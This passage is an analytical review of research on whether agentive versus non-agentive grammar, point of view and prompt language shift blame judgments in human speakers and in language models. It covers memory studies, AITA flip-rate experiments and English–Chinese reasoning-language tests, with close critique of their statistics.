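The learners' descriptions suggest a simple reason. Spanish speakers often added the missing information to their English, with sentences such as "The woman pushed the bottle by accident". English speakers often left it out of their Spanish, and some used *se* for intentional events too. Many of the Spanish speakers had therefore said the correct answer aloud a few minutes before the test. The result still matters for witnesses, who usually have to describe what they saw, but it doesn't show that Spanish speakers would remember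 intentions better if they watched in silence. Filipović limits the claim to situations in which people use language.

The descriptions also raise doubts about how stable these habits are. Students in Zaragoza, Spain, used a *se* sentence in 77% to 100% of their descriptions of each of the five accidents, and their remaining answers left out the relevant information. The Chilean students in the 2008 study used agentive descriptions for 62.5% of accidents. English speakers varied too. Students in Britain used agentive descriptions for about 54% of Filipović's accidents, compared with 79% at Stanford. The films were different, and regional habits may be as well. But the gap between these two groups of English speakers is wider than the gap between English and Japanese speakers who watched the same films. A claim that one language is more agentive than another should therefore be based on descriptions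 of the same events, preferably from more than one group of speakers per language.

Bilinguals who are about equally good at English and Spanish seem to keep the Spanish habit of mentioning whether an event was intentional, whichever language they speak. *First language versus second language effect on memory for motion events* (Filipović, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which such bilinguals tended to do this in both languages, and remembered intentionality equally well in each. That experiment kept both languages active by giving instructions in one while participants spoke the other, so a bilingual who spends the whole day in English might behave differently.

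English speakers were better at remembering the person in Fausey's studies and worse at remembering the excuse in Filipović's. Both differences would push English speakers towards more blame, but neither researcher's memory experiments asked participants to blame anyone.

### Attention to the person who acts

Evidence is mixed on whether some languages draw attention away from the person who acts. *The Agent Preference in Visual Event Apprehension* (2023) compared speakers of Basque and Spanish. Both groups responded faster and more accurately to questions about the agent than about the patient. Basque speakers were more accurate than Spanish speakers about agents and less accurate about patients. But when participants described the events, the two groups were equally specific about agents, and Basque speakers were more specific about patients. Language may affect what people notice first,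 but it does not seem to remove a general tendency to notice whoever is acting.

Japanese speakers' results are harder to reconcile with the proposed chain. Qu and Miwa (2025), in *Conceptualisation of event roles in L1 and L2 by Japanese learners*, started from a different feature of Japanese, its speakers' tendency to describe a scene from the viewpoint of the person in it, even when an animal is acting. When shown a shark chasing a man, they are more likely than English speakers to make the man the subject and say he is escaping. Qu and Miwa therefore expected Japanese speakers to remember people better when something was happening to them, and English speakers to remember animals and disasters better when these were the agents.

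The experiment used 200 line drawings of animals chasing people, people chasing animals, people throwing objects and disasters threatening people. Participants saw two drawings, one to eight seconds apart, and judged whether they matched, ignoring left-right orientation. Sometimes only the agent changed, and sometimes only the patient.

As Qu and Miwa predicted, Japanese speakers were better at noticing a change in the person being chased by an animal or threatened by a disaster. English speakers were no better at noticing a different animal or disaster, although Qu and Miwa had predicted they would be. Japanese speakers were also better at noticing a different person chasing an animal, where Qu and Miwa had expected no difference. These results don't suggest that Japanese speakers generally pay less attention to agents.

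This doesn't directly contradict Fausey's results, because chasing and throwing are not accidents. The difference between the groups also may not reflect language alone. Qu and Miwa recruited the English speakers on a website that pays people for small online tasks, and suggest that some may have lacked motivation. They excluded 12 of the 61 English speakers, but none of the 48 Japanese speakers, for scoring too close to guessing. If the remaining English speakers worked less carefully, that could explain some of the Japanese advantage, though probably not why it was larger for some kinds of drawing than others.

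Comparing the Japanese participants with each other avoids that problem. Those who rated their English more highly were better at noticing a change in an animal that was chasing someone and worse at noticing a change in the person it chased. Learning English may have shifted their attention towards agents. However, people who become good at English also differ in other ways, and the pattern was less consistent when English was measured by a vocabulary test instead of self-ratings.

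Broader research on memory is also divided. *Between Two Grammatical Gender Systems* (2025) lists five studies, including the 2011 English–Spanish study, in which differences between languages affected what people recalled, and four in which they did not.

### From description to blame

Even if the memory effect is real, it may be too small to change blame much. Suppose that people who score one standard deviation higher on memory for who did it also give 0.3 standard deviations more blame. That number is only a guess, but it gives an idea of the scale. The English and Japanese speakers differed by 0.35 standard deviations in memory for accidents, so the expected difference in blame would be

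*d*(blame) = 0.3 × 0.35 ≈ 0.1

An experimenter would need roughly 1,600 speakers of each language to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Many questions of fault also don't depend on memory. Everyone at the table may know whose sleeve caught the candle and still disagree about how much to blame her. If the way people habitually describe events affects that disagreement, it probably doesn't do so by changing what they remember.

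Buyruk and Boroditsky (2023) tested whether the way people describe an event is related to how they assign blame and punishment in *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?* Participants watched an event in which someone caused damage intentionally, caused it by accident or was only a bystander. They described what had happened, said whether they thought it was intentional and decided how much the person should pay. Those who chose agentive descriptions tended to set higher damages. Participants used their own words, so they could not have been taking a hint about blame from someone else's wording.

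But a judgment about intention could have produced both the agentive description and the higher payment. Participants who thought the outcome was intentional were more likely to describe it agentively, and people generally charge more for intentional damage. To test whether the description itself affects payment, researchers would need to compare people who watched the same accident, agreed that it was an accident and still described it differently. Buyruk and Boroditsky announced a second study that would compare speakers of languages with different habits of describing accidents. Its results would be the most direct evidence on whether those speakers blame differently, but the 2023 abstract does not include them.

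The closest evidence so far comes from people's memories of their own accidents. Toskos Dils (2025), in *Language Shapes Blame and Victimhood in Bilinguals’ Autobiographical Memory*, asked people who were about equally proficient in Spanish and English to write about two accidents they had been in, one from childhood and one from adulthood. Participants also rated how far they had been to blame and how far they had been a victim. Those who wrote in English were equally likely to recall accidents they had caused and accidents in which they were the victim, while those who wrote in Spanish recalled more in which they were the victim.

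Toskos Dils assigned the language at random, so the two groups should have been alike on average in upbringing, education and attitudes to accidents. This makes the study a much better test than comparing people at Stanford with people in Chile. It is also the closest human equivalent to giving the same AI system a prompt in two languages. The study has appeared only as a one-paragraph conference abstract, without the number of participants or the size of the difference, so it is hard to know how much to rely on it.

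Random assignment doesn't show why the language mattered. Spanish grammar might lead someone to remember dropping a plate as something that happened to them. But a language can also remind people of where they used it. A bilingual who spoke Spanish at home and English at school might recall more family accidents in Spanish, and a small child at home may more often be the one who gets hurt. The writers may then have recalled different accidents in Spanish but judged each one just as they would have in English. Asking them to recall an accident in one language and rate their blame for it in the other would help distinguish these explanations.

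## Whether the grammar of a description changes a model's judgment

Comparing speakers of different languages can't easily isolate the effect of grammar. With a language model, an experimenter can keep the language and the case fixed, rewrite one clause and repeat the question. Several studies have done something like this in English, but few were about blame, and none of those below compares "she broke the vase" with "the vase broke".

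### Who did what to whom

To judge fault sensibly, a model has to keep track of who did what, however the sentence is constructed. "The lawyer saved the author" and "the author was saved by the lawyer" describe the same event, while "the author saved the lawyer" describes the opposite one in almost the same words. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' internal representations reflect who acted on whom in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* As a model reads a sentence, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and researchers can measure how similar two lists are.

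In all four models tested, the activations for the original sentence were closer to those for the reversed event than to those for the passive version. About 120 students who rated the same kinds of sentence pair instead judged the passive version more similar to the original.

Information about who saved whom could still sit in a small part of the models' activations. To check, Denning and colleagues wrote 1,200 sentences about one person giving something to another, in 12 constructions, and trained simple classifiers to tell whether two sentences had the same giver. Classifiers that used the activations mostly scored below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. But a classifier that used one of the model BERT's attention heads, which control how much each word draws on the others, scored 79%. The models did encode who did what, but this affected their overall representation of a sentence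 less than its grammar did.

Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, used an invented verb, "blorked". People and models learned from active sentences which nouns could blork which others, then had to place the nouns in passive sentences. People did about as well as with active sentences, even when white things blorked red things and the verb had no plausible meaning. The models did worse on passives in that case, but some did well when the sentences described people blorking drinks, which makes the verb resemble "sip" or "gulp".

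These results probably matter little for whether a current model understands "the vase was broken by John", because the models in both studies had at most 8 billion parameters, most were several years old, and "break" is a very common verb. The more useful finding is that changing the construction can alter a model's activations a lot even when the event stays the same. Wording might therefore affect a model's judgments, but only a test that elicits those judgments can show whether it does.

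### Active and passive versions of a break-in

*Contextual StereoSet* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) mainly studies how context affects stereotyping, but an appendix tests the effect of grammatical voice on four models in two short scenarios. In one, a company is filling a senior analyst post, and the model predicts which of three candidates most hiring managers would prefer. In the other, a passer-by sees someone break into a parked car, and the model predicts whether the passer-by will go to the police, call a family member or knock on a neighbour's door.

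| Construction | Hiring example | Predicted choice of the Harvard candidate | Predicted report to the police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | a startup is hiring for a post | 85.2% | 76.8% |
| Passive with "by" | a post is being filled by hiring managers | 83.0% | 80.6% |
| Passive without "by" | a post is being filled | 86.1% | 75.8% |
| Passive with "get" | a post is getting filled | 87.5% | 77.5% |

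The police figures range from 75.8% to 80.6%, a gap of 4.8 points, and the appendix reports neither a significance test nor the number of responses. If each construction had 352 responses, as in the hiring scenario, chance would produce a gap at least this large between two constructions picked in advance about 12% of the time. The evidence for a real difference is even weaker because this gap was the largest of six possible comparisons and many responses were repeats from the same model.

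Basu and Chakraborty suggest that mentioning the agent makes the crime seem more serious. But the active version also mentions an agent ("someone"), and its figure is only one point higher than the figure for the passive without an agent. Elsewhere in the paper, they report one statistically significant shift. The passive made GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, 13.2 points less likely to predict a report to the police.

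The question was about a witness's behaviour, so a model could assign the thief all the blame under all four wordings and still give different answers about what the witness would do. The test also can't be extended to non-agentive descriptions, because English has no sentence like "the car broke into". Basu and Chakraborty cite Fausey and Boroditsky as evidence that passives reduce perceived responsibility, but the restaurant-fire experiments didn't test passives.

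There is better evidence that the passive can change a model's opinions. Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, asked four small open models how far they agreed with 239 political statements, on a scale from 1 to 7, and then rewrote the statements in several ways. They asked each question 30 times, which let them separate the effect of wording from random variation between answers. They report the typical difference between two wordings as

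typical shift = √(2 × variance due to wording)

and measure random variation in the same way. The figures below follow from the variances in the paper.

| Model | Typical shift between active and passive | Random variation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 1.1 points | 0.3 points |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.4 | 0.3 |

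Some of these shifts may be reactions to bad English, such as the passive "Vaccination certificate should be able to be requested by organizers of events upon entry." The models also shifted more when a statement began "It is the vaccination certificate that organizers of events should be able to request", which keeps the organisers as the subject of an active verb. So the models were sensitive to sentence structure in general, and the results don't show that they were especially sensitive to who appears as the agent.

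Huang and colleagues also looked for where in the model the shift occurs. They copied activations from a model's run on the original statement into its run on the rewritten one, one layer at a time, and checked whether this restored the original rating. Copying worked most reliably in the middle and later layers. For passives, they could run this test only on the smallest Gemma model, because the other models' ratings changed sides too rarely. The method shows where copying is enough to restore the rating, which may be well after the two runs begin to differ.

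### Point of view in everyday disputes

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) is the largest study of how models answer direct questions about fault. It uses 2,939 posts from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole" forum, written between January and March 2025. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) judged each post, choosing one of five verdicts: narrator at fault, other party at fault, everyone at fault, no one at fault, or more information needed.

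A fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rewrote the posts in 11 ways, which fall into three groups. The four models gave 129,156 verdicts on the rewritten posts. The flip rate is the share of these verdicts that differed from the model's usual verdict on the original post.

| Kind of rewriting | Example | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Surface detail | adding a sentence about the weather | 7.5% |
| Persuasion | adding "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
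| Point of view | changing "I dated my ex" to "The main person dated their partner" | 24.3% |

Models sometimes give a different judgment when they see exactly the same post again. GPT-4.1 did so for about 4% of posts and DeepSeek V3 for about 13%. The surface changes had little or no effect beyond this baseline. Changing the point of view clearly had an effect, with flip rates from 17.2% for GPT-4.1 to 30.2% for Qwen2.5.

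Flip rates also depended heavily on the original verdict:

| Original verdict | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| No one at fault | 54.0% |
| Everyone at fault | 50.6% |
| Narrator at fault | 29.8% |
| Other party at fault | 8.9% |

The order of these rates is more reliable than their exact values. "Other party at fault" made up 55.6% of the original verdicts, so the rates imply an overall flip rate of at least 18%, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva report 12.4% across all the rewritings. They also give the rate for "no one at fault" as 30.2% in one place. The pattern still makes sense, because cases in which a model finds no one at fault could often go either way. Many accidents are like this, so any effect of wording on a model's verdict will probably be larger for a knocked-over candle than for a case in which someone has plainly behaved badly.

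Point of view matters more for this subject than the other kinds of rewriting because it changes the relation between the speaker and the person who acted. "I broke the vase" and "the main person broke the vase" are both agentive descriptions, but only the first is an admission, which people may judge more gently. A model might do the same, or it might go easier on a narrator who is also the user. After the change of point of view, the models blamed the narrator alone less often and the other party alone less often, and they more often blamed everyone or no one. Sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right, doesn't explain these results well by itself.

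However, the 24.3% figure covers two rewrites, and only one of them changes the grammatical person. The original posts were already in the first person, and the "first-person" rewrite kept "I" but removed references to Reddit and replaced "Am I the asshole?" with "Am I at fault?". The models also chose from differently worded verdicts. The first-person rewrite still flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person rewrite. Most of the instability may therefore come from the new question, the new answer options or Gemini's rewriting of the whole post. Comparing the two rewrites directly would give a much better estimate of the effect of saying "I".

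The rewriting may also have changed the facts slightly. In the example above, an "ex" became a "partner". Two reviewers checked 100 rewritten posts and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict, but one noticed unintended changes in 19% and the other in 8%. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that even careful changes of point of view can affect how much agency or intention a story implies.

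The persuasion results resemble the human cases in which conspicuous wording backfires. One narrator questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models found no one at fault in the original post, but three blamed him when its closing question was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Across all posts, such self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. It may have made the narrator's motives seem suspect, but the edit also removed a sign of self-doubt, and a narrator who doubts himself may reasonably seem less at fault.

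The form of the question also affected verdicts. Asking for the explanation before the verdict instead of after it changed 22.8% of verdicts on unaltered posts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the form of the question has more influence than the story's wording. I think the comparison overstates the question's influence, because they chose equal numbers of posts with each verdict for these tests. This made the "no one" and "everyone" verdicts, which change easily, much more common than in the full dataset.

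Models designed to write out longer reasoning also gave unstable verdicts. Four of them, including DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, changed 19.4% of their verdicts on the same selection of posts. All of these models are now well behind the best ones, and newer models may be more consistent.

### Intention and obligation inside the models

If grammar does change a model's verdict, it might do so by changing how intentional the act seems. Yu and colleagues, whose artillery story separated responsibility from blame, also looked inside models for five things that people consider when they judge someone:

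- whether the person acted deliberately
- whether the person acted freely
- whether the person knew, or should have known, what would happen
- whether the person could have prevented it
- whether the person had a duty to prevent it.

The study first compared 32 models with two psychology experts, using 7,639 questions on which the experts agreed. Each answer rated responsibility or blame as none, low, medium or high. The best model, Grok-4.3, matched the experts 58% of the time.

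Yu and colleagues then trained classifiers to detect each of the five elements in five smaller models, using the activations just before the model gave its answer. Accuracy was highest for intention and obligation, approaching 90% in three models. To test whether this information affected the models' ratings, they shifted the activations in the direction associated with, for example, more intention. For intention and obligation, this reliably moved ratings of responsibility and blame as expected in all five models, at two of the depths tested. The effects of the other elements varied more between models.

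This suggests a way to study grammar, although Yu and colleagues didn't vary it. A researcher could give a model agentive and non-agentive accounts of the same accident and read its estimate of intention after each. If "she toppled the candle" raised both that estimate and the blame rating, the model would probably be treating the transitive verb as a hint that she acted deliberately. If only the blame rating rose, grammar would have to be affecting blame in some other way.

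### The missing restaurant-fire experiment

Searches found no version of the restaurant-fire experiment run on language models, though unpublished attempts may exist. The replication by Tonković and colleagues shows that the materials are ready to use.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) shows that similar replications are feasible. It used language models to rerun an experiment in which anger made people judge legal cases more harshly. The researchers steered the models' activations towards anger and asked the models to rate blame and punishment. Models that reasoned before answering tended to become harsher, as people do, but turning off the reasoning weakened or reversed the effect in some of them. The legal cases stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't show how models respond when a case is described differently.

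*Modeling Subjective Assessments of Guilt in Newspaper Crime Narratives* (2020) describes models trained to predict how guilty readers would consider a suspect after reading a crime report. It cites the restaurant-fire results as a reason to expect subtle wording to matter. But a model that accurately predicts readers' judgments should reproduce the effect of wording on them, whether or not wording affects the model's own judgments of guilt.

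*Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* reports that three models judged people working together on a task mostly by how much each person did, whereas human judges cared more about how hard people tried or could have tried. "She overturned the table" presents Mrs. Smith as doing more than "the table overturned" does, so a model that judges mainly by what people did might respond to that difference more strongly than a human reader. This is a guess, since the task involved cooperation rather than accidents.

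A direct test on models would need some changes from the human version. The original story and its results have been public since 2010, so a model may recognise them from training and give the answer it associates with the study. New accident stories, such as the thirteen that Posavec wrote in Croatian, would reduce that risk. The test should also ask for a blame rating or a payment amount, because a shift as small as the one in people's ratings could easily leave a verdict of "at fault" unchanged.

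Comparisons between models and people should also use raw ratings and dollar amounts, because Cohen's *d* depends on how much individual answers vary and would be misleading. People disagree a lot about Mrs. Smith, but one model asked the same question 200 times may give nearly the same rating each time. If its ratings averaged 4.2 and 4.0 for the two wordings, with a standard deviation of 0.1, *d* would be 2, almost four times the human figure, for a difference of a fifth of a point.

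## Whether the language of the prompt changes a model's verdict of fault

In the English experiments, researchers could rewrite one clause and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. Changing the prompt language replaces every word, and it usually changes the language of the model's reasoning too. If a model blames someone in English and excuses them in Chinese, it may have interpreted the Chinese story differently, or it may have interpreted both stories the same way but applied a more lenient standard when reasoning in Chinese.

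Early studies had mixed results. *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (2024) tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on moral dilemmas in several languages. The models leaned towards the same resolution in every language for two of the dilemmas, but their answers to a third, about a student, varied considerably.

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) asked 19 models in more than 100 languages to choose whose lives to save. Most models didn't match human preferences well, and the match was about as close in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. Their answers may still have differed between languages, since a model can agree with people equally often in two languages while giving different answers in each.

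In *Moral Reasoning Across Languages* (2025), five models scored between 86% and 96% on a set of moral questions in English and between 54% and 87% in Vietnamese. The paper calls their judgments inconsistent, partly because most of its statistical comparisons between languages were not significant. A non-significant result normally means the test found no clear difference, so the gap in accuracy is better evidence of inconsistency. But the gap may only show that the models read Vietnamese less well.

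### Four combinations of story and reasoning

In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) separately varied the input language, in which the story is written, and the reasoning language, in which the model reasons about it. They used English and Chinese, which gives four combinations. Two of these are mismatched: an English story with Chinese reasoning, and a Chinese story with English reasoning.

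The team took 847 stories from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole" forum, whose readers had judged the narrator to be in the wrong in 53.6% of cases. Another 1,048 came from a Chinese collection of multiple-choice moral questions, which the team rewrote as first-person stories in the same style. Language models then translated each set into the other language.

For each story, a model had to decide whether the narrator had acted wrongly or reasonably. The question kept the same English wording in all four conditions, and only a short instruction about the reasoning language changed. This avoids translating a word like "fault", but it also means the all-Chinese condition differs from what a Chinese user would normally write.

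Nine of the 13 models completed all four conditions. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini did not reason in Chinese when instructed to, and Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Maverick don't write out separate reasoning. For these four, Li and colleagues compared only the all-English and all-Chinese conditions.

In one Reddit story, the narrator's sister and brother-in-law are staying with her after losing their flat because of their child's medical debts. She asks them to stop showering together because it makes her husband uncomfortable. In the all-English condition, the verdict went against her for imposing a needless rule on guests under great stress. In the all-Chinese condition, it went in her favour, on the grounds that homeowners can set basic rules and that shared bathing can be awkward in a Chinese family. Li and colleagues chose this example because the verdict changed, so it isn't typical.

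### Separating the two effects

Let *Y*(input, reasoning) be the percentage of stories in which a model blames the narrator, with EN for English and CN for Chinese. The effect of each language is the average change in this percentage when that language changes and the other stays the same:

input effect = ½ × ( |*Y*(CN, EN) − *Y*(EN, EN)| + |*Y*(CN, CN) − *Y*(EN, CN)| )

reasoning effect = ½ × ( |*Y*(EN, CN) − *Y*(EN, EN)| + |*Y*(CN, CN) − *Y*(CN, EN)| )

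Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Invented blame rates | English reasoning | Chinese reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| English story | 46% | 38% |
| Chinese story | 43% | 36% |

Translating the story into Chinese lowers the blame rate by 3 points when the model reasons in English (46% to 43%) and by 2 points when it reasons in Chinese (38% to 36%), so the average input effect is 2.5 points. Switching the reasoning from English to Chinese lowers the rate by 8 points for the English story and 7 points for the Chinese one, so the average reasoning effect is 7.5 points. An experimenter who compared only 46% with 36% would see a 10-point drop but couldn't tell how much of it came from the language of the story and how much from the language of the reasoning.

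The vertical bars remove minus signs, so the formulas measure how far the blame rate moves but not in which direction. They also use totals, so opposite changes cancel out. If translating 100 stories changed ten verdicts from guilty to innocent and ten from innocent to guilty, the input effect would be zero even though 20 verdicts had changed.

### A larger shift from the reasoning language

Averaged over the nine models, the reasoning effect was 7.2 points for the Reddit stories and the input effect was 3.5. For the Chinese-origin stories, the figures were 6.9 and 3.3. Li and colleagues conclude that the reasoning language matters about twice as much as the input language.

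That conclusion holds for the overall blame rate but not for individual verdicts. Averaging the flip rates that the paper gives for each model produces a different picture:

| Average flip rate | Only the input language changes | Only the reasoning language changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit stories | 18.3% | 17.8% |
| Chinese-origin stories | 16.1% | 13.1% |

Translating the story therefore changed at least as many verdicts as changing the reasoning language did. But the changes from translation largely cancelled out, while reasoning in Chinese mostly shifted verdicts from blaming the narrator to not blaming them. In 13,017 pairs of answers to the Reddit stories that differed only in reasoning language, 19.3% of verdicts changed. About 68% of those changes were in that direction, for a net shift of about 7 percentage points.

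The blame rate shows whether Chinese speakers get more lenient verdicts overall, but someone who wants to know whether they would get the same verdict about their own quarrel in both languages needs the flip rate. By that measure, the input language is just as important.

The two-to-one ratio is also uncertain. Applying the formulas to the paper's blame rates for each model and condition gives 11.3 and 7.2 points for the Reddit stories and 6.2 and 2.0 for the Chinese-origin ones. Some of the Reddit figures conflict with each other. Grok 4's reported blame rate moved by about 19 points when only the reasoning language changed, but only 12% of its verdicts reportedly flipped, which is impossible. The reasoning effect is larger in every version of the calculation, but its exact size is unclear.

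### More lenient verdicts in Chinese

For the Reddit stories, nine of the 13 models blamed the narrator less often in the all-Chinese condition than in the all-English one. The average drop was about 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1 to 11. For the Chinese-origin stories, 12 of the 13 became more lenient. The matched conditions do not appear to have the problem with the Grok figures, so these rates are more reliable:

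| Narrator blamed | Reddit, all English | Reddit, all Chinese | Chinese-origin, all English | Chinese-origin, all Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5 | 54.9% | 30.9% | 45.1% | 31.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 43.4% | 31.3% | 31.4% | 26.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 29.9% | 14.8% | 27.3% | 22.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.7% | 44.8% | 34.5% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.5% | 61.0% | 42.1% | 37.3% |
| Nemotron Nano | 27.5% | 21.5% | 18.1% | 31.8% |

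Ernie, from the Chinese company Baidu, changed most on the Reddit stories. Claude's blame rate barely changed, but 15.6% of its verdicts on those stories flipped between the two conditions. Gemini's verdicts became harsher on one set of stories and more lenient on the other, so the direction of the shift can depend on the material.

The models were already lenient in English. They blamed the narrator in an average of 39.6% of the Reddit stories, compared with 53.6% for the forum's readers, and in 29.7% of the Chinese-origin stories, compared with a human baseline of 50%. Neither baseline represents people in general. Reddit readers who comment on other people's quarrels may be unusually severe, and the 50% comes from converting answers to the original multiple-choice questions into verdicts, so nobody in the original collection judged the rewritten stories. Still, the gap between the models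 and the human baselines was larger than the average difference between English and Chinese.

A more lenient verdict could mean either that the model assigns the narrator less responsibility or that it accepts an excuse more readily. The Ghent question covers only whether the narrator acted wrongly, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Yu and colleagues wrote their cases in both Chinese and English, with separate questions about responsibility and blame, and had experts judge the cases in each language separately. Researchers could use these materials to test which of the two judgments changes.

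### What the instruction to reason in Chinese controls

Li and colleagues set the reasoning language with an instruction that begins "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese." The instruction controls the language of the text that the model writes before its verdict, but not the computations that produce that text, which could be much the same whichever language the model writes in.

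The instruction also tells the model to act as a Chinese speaker, and the model writes both its reasoning and its final explanation in Chinese. The role alone might lead a model to judge a family quarrel by norms it treats as Chinese, even if it reasoned in English.

To check for role-playing, the team gave three models 30 stories with a new instruction to answer in Chinese but apply the same moral standards as in English. Under the original Chinese instruction, 50.0% of Ernie's verdicts differed from its English ones, and the new instruction reduced this to 36.7%. The figure fell from 28.6% to 25.0% for Qwen3 and from 11.5% to 7.7% for Claude. This suggests that role-playing explains only part of the effect, although with 30 stories, one or two changed verdicts are enough to produce some of these reductions.

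Models also didn't always reason in the language they were told to use. They nearly always reasoned in Chinese about English stories when told to, but several kept reasoning in Chinese about Chinese stories when told to use English. Ernie followed that instruction for 37% of the Reddit stories and none of the Chinese-origin ones. Yet it blamed the narrator in 43.6% of the Chinese-origin stories when told to reason in English and 31.5% when told to reason in Chinese. Since Ernie never reasoned in English about these stories, the 12-point difference presumably came from something else in the instruction, such as the role.

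The estimate is more reliable for the six models that followed the reasoning-language instruction more than 90% of the time. Across both sets of stories, their reasoning effect averaged 5.2 points and their input effect 3.5, a ratio of about 1.5. For the three models that followed it less often, the reasoning effect was 10.7 points and the input effect 3.1. Much of the apparent effect of reasoning language therefore came from the models for which the test was least reliable.

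The reasoning was also shorter in Chinese, with about a quarter as many characters as in English. Most of this difference may be due to the writing system, since Chinese needs far fewer characters to say the same thing, so it does not necessarily mean that the models deliberated less.

### Translation and accidental rewording

The Chinese versions of the Reddit stories were not always literal, because Li and colleagues had asked for natural, colloquial translations with cultural adaptation where appropriate. In one story, YouTube clips became videos on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, and a text message became a WeChat link. A reader would reasonably assume that the translated story takes place in China, and might judge it by different expectations. Some of the input effect could therefore come from the change of setting rather than the language.

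The team repeated the Reddit experiment with Google Translate for eight of the models. The average effects hardly changed, at 3.3 points for input and 7.8 for reasoning, so the original translator was probably not responsible for them. The results for individual models show where the averages come from:

| Google Translate version | Input effect | Reasoning effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5 | 6.7 points | 27.9 points |
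| DeepSeek R1 | 2.8 | 10.4 |
| Nemotron Nano | 0.8 | 7.7 |
| Average of the other five models | 3.3 | 3.3 |

For the other five models, the two effects were equal on average. The twofold difference is therefore better described as high sensitivity to the reasoning language in a few models than as a general pattern.

The leniency shift was also smaller with Google's translations. Six of the eight models still became more lenient in the all-Chinese condition, but the average drop was 2.6 points, compared with 5.6 for the original translations. That difference could be due to chance, so the repeat is better evidence for the direction of the shift than for its size.

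Bilingual members of the team also read a sample of the translations and found that they kept the stories' meaning and moral framing. The team did not check whether agentive descriptions stayed agentive, so part of the input effect could come from changes in grammar, such as "I broke her phone" becoming "her phone broke".

There was no second English version of each story either, so it is hard to know how many verdicts any rewording would have changed. *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough comparison. The researchers took 11,270 conflicts from the same Reddit forum and had a model rewrite them so that only one person's gender changed. This flipped between 5.2% and 19.1% of verdicts, depending on the model tested. When they repeated the same prompt several times, 90% to 99% of verdicts matched the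 most common one.

In the Ghent study, 15.6% to 36.5% of verdicts on the Reddit stories flipped between the all-English and all-Chinese conditions. So changing the language seems to matter somewhat more than changing one person's gender. The comparison isn't exact, because the studies used different models and Sharma and colleagues kept only posts on which at least 70% of readers agreed. Verdicts on such clear cases should be harder to change.

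### Six languages and thirteen open models

A study of only English and Chinese can't show whether Chinese is special or whether any move away from English has similar effects. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Its latest version tests 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Most of the questions are about whether an action or an excuse is acceptable, which is close to asking about fault.

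Farid and colleagues translated two English question sets and one Chinese set into the other languages. They wrote the whole prompt in the language being tested and told the models to reason in it. Their results therefore combine the effects of input language, reasoning language and question wording.

Models often gave a different verdict when the same case was translated. For questions of English origin, their English verdicts differed from their Spanish verdicts 18% of the time, from their Russian verdicts 20% of the time and from their Chinese verdicts 21% of the time. For questions of Chinese origin, their English and Chinese verdicts differed 18% of the time.

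One question asks whether it is reasonable to stop exercising with a trainer who is taking a break because of overwork. The same model accepted this excuse in Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish, rejected it in Arabic, and gave no readable verdict in Hindi. The English and Chinese explanations mentioned the trainer's overwork or need for rest. The Arabic explanation concluded that the trainer could no longer train people effectively, so continuing would be pointless. That seems to be a reason to stop, so the model may have misread the question rather than applied a different standard.

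The study also used a fourth collection, whose cases and human judgments came from speakers of each language. This should avoid problems of translation. Farid and colleagues used F1 to score how well the models' choices matched those of the majority of these speakers:

| Language | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
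| Hindi | 0.32 |

Farid and colleagues take this as evidence that English has an advantage that doesn't depend on where the questions came from. But the Hindi score is too low to say much about moral judgment. On questions with two possible actions, each correct half the time, a model that always chose the first would get

F1 = ½ × (2 × 0.5 × 1) / (0.5 + 1) + ½ × 0 ≈ 0.33

which is about the score the models got in Hindi. The results for some individual models are even stranger. On questions about duties, the largest Gemma 4 model in the study scored 0.94 in English and 0.11 in Arabic. It's hard to think of a difference in moral outlook that would produce this gap. More likely, the model often failed to give a readable answer or mixed up the two answer codes.

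The Chinese-origin questions have a similar problem. The best average score was 0.51, in Russian, with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind. If acceptable and unacceptable actions were about equally common, guessing would score nearly as well, so these scores can't show which language the models judged best in.

The gaps shrank with model size in Qwen3.5 but not in Gemma 4. Between the 2-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, performance improved most in Arabic and Hindi, as one would expect if the small models simply had trouble with those languages. Gemma 4's performance in those languages went up and down as the models got larger, and its largest version did worse than some smaller ones.

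### Similar reasoning, different verdicts

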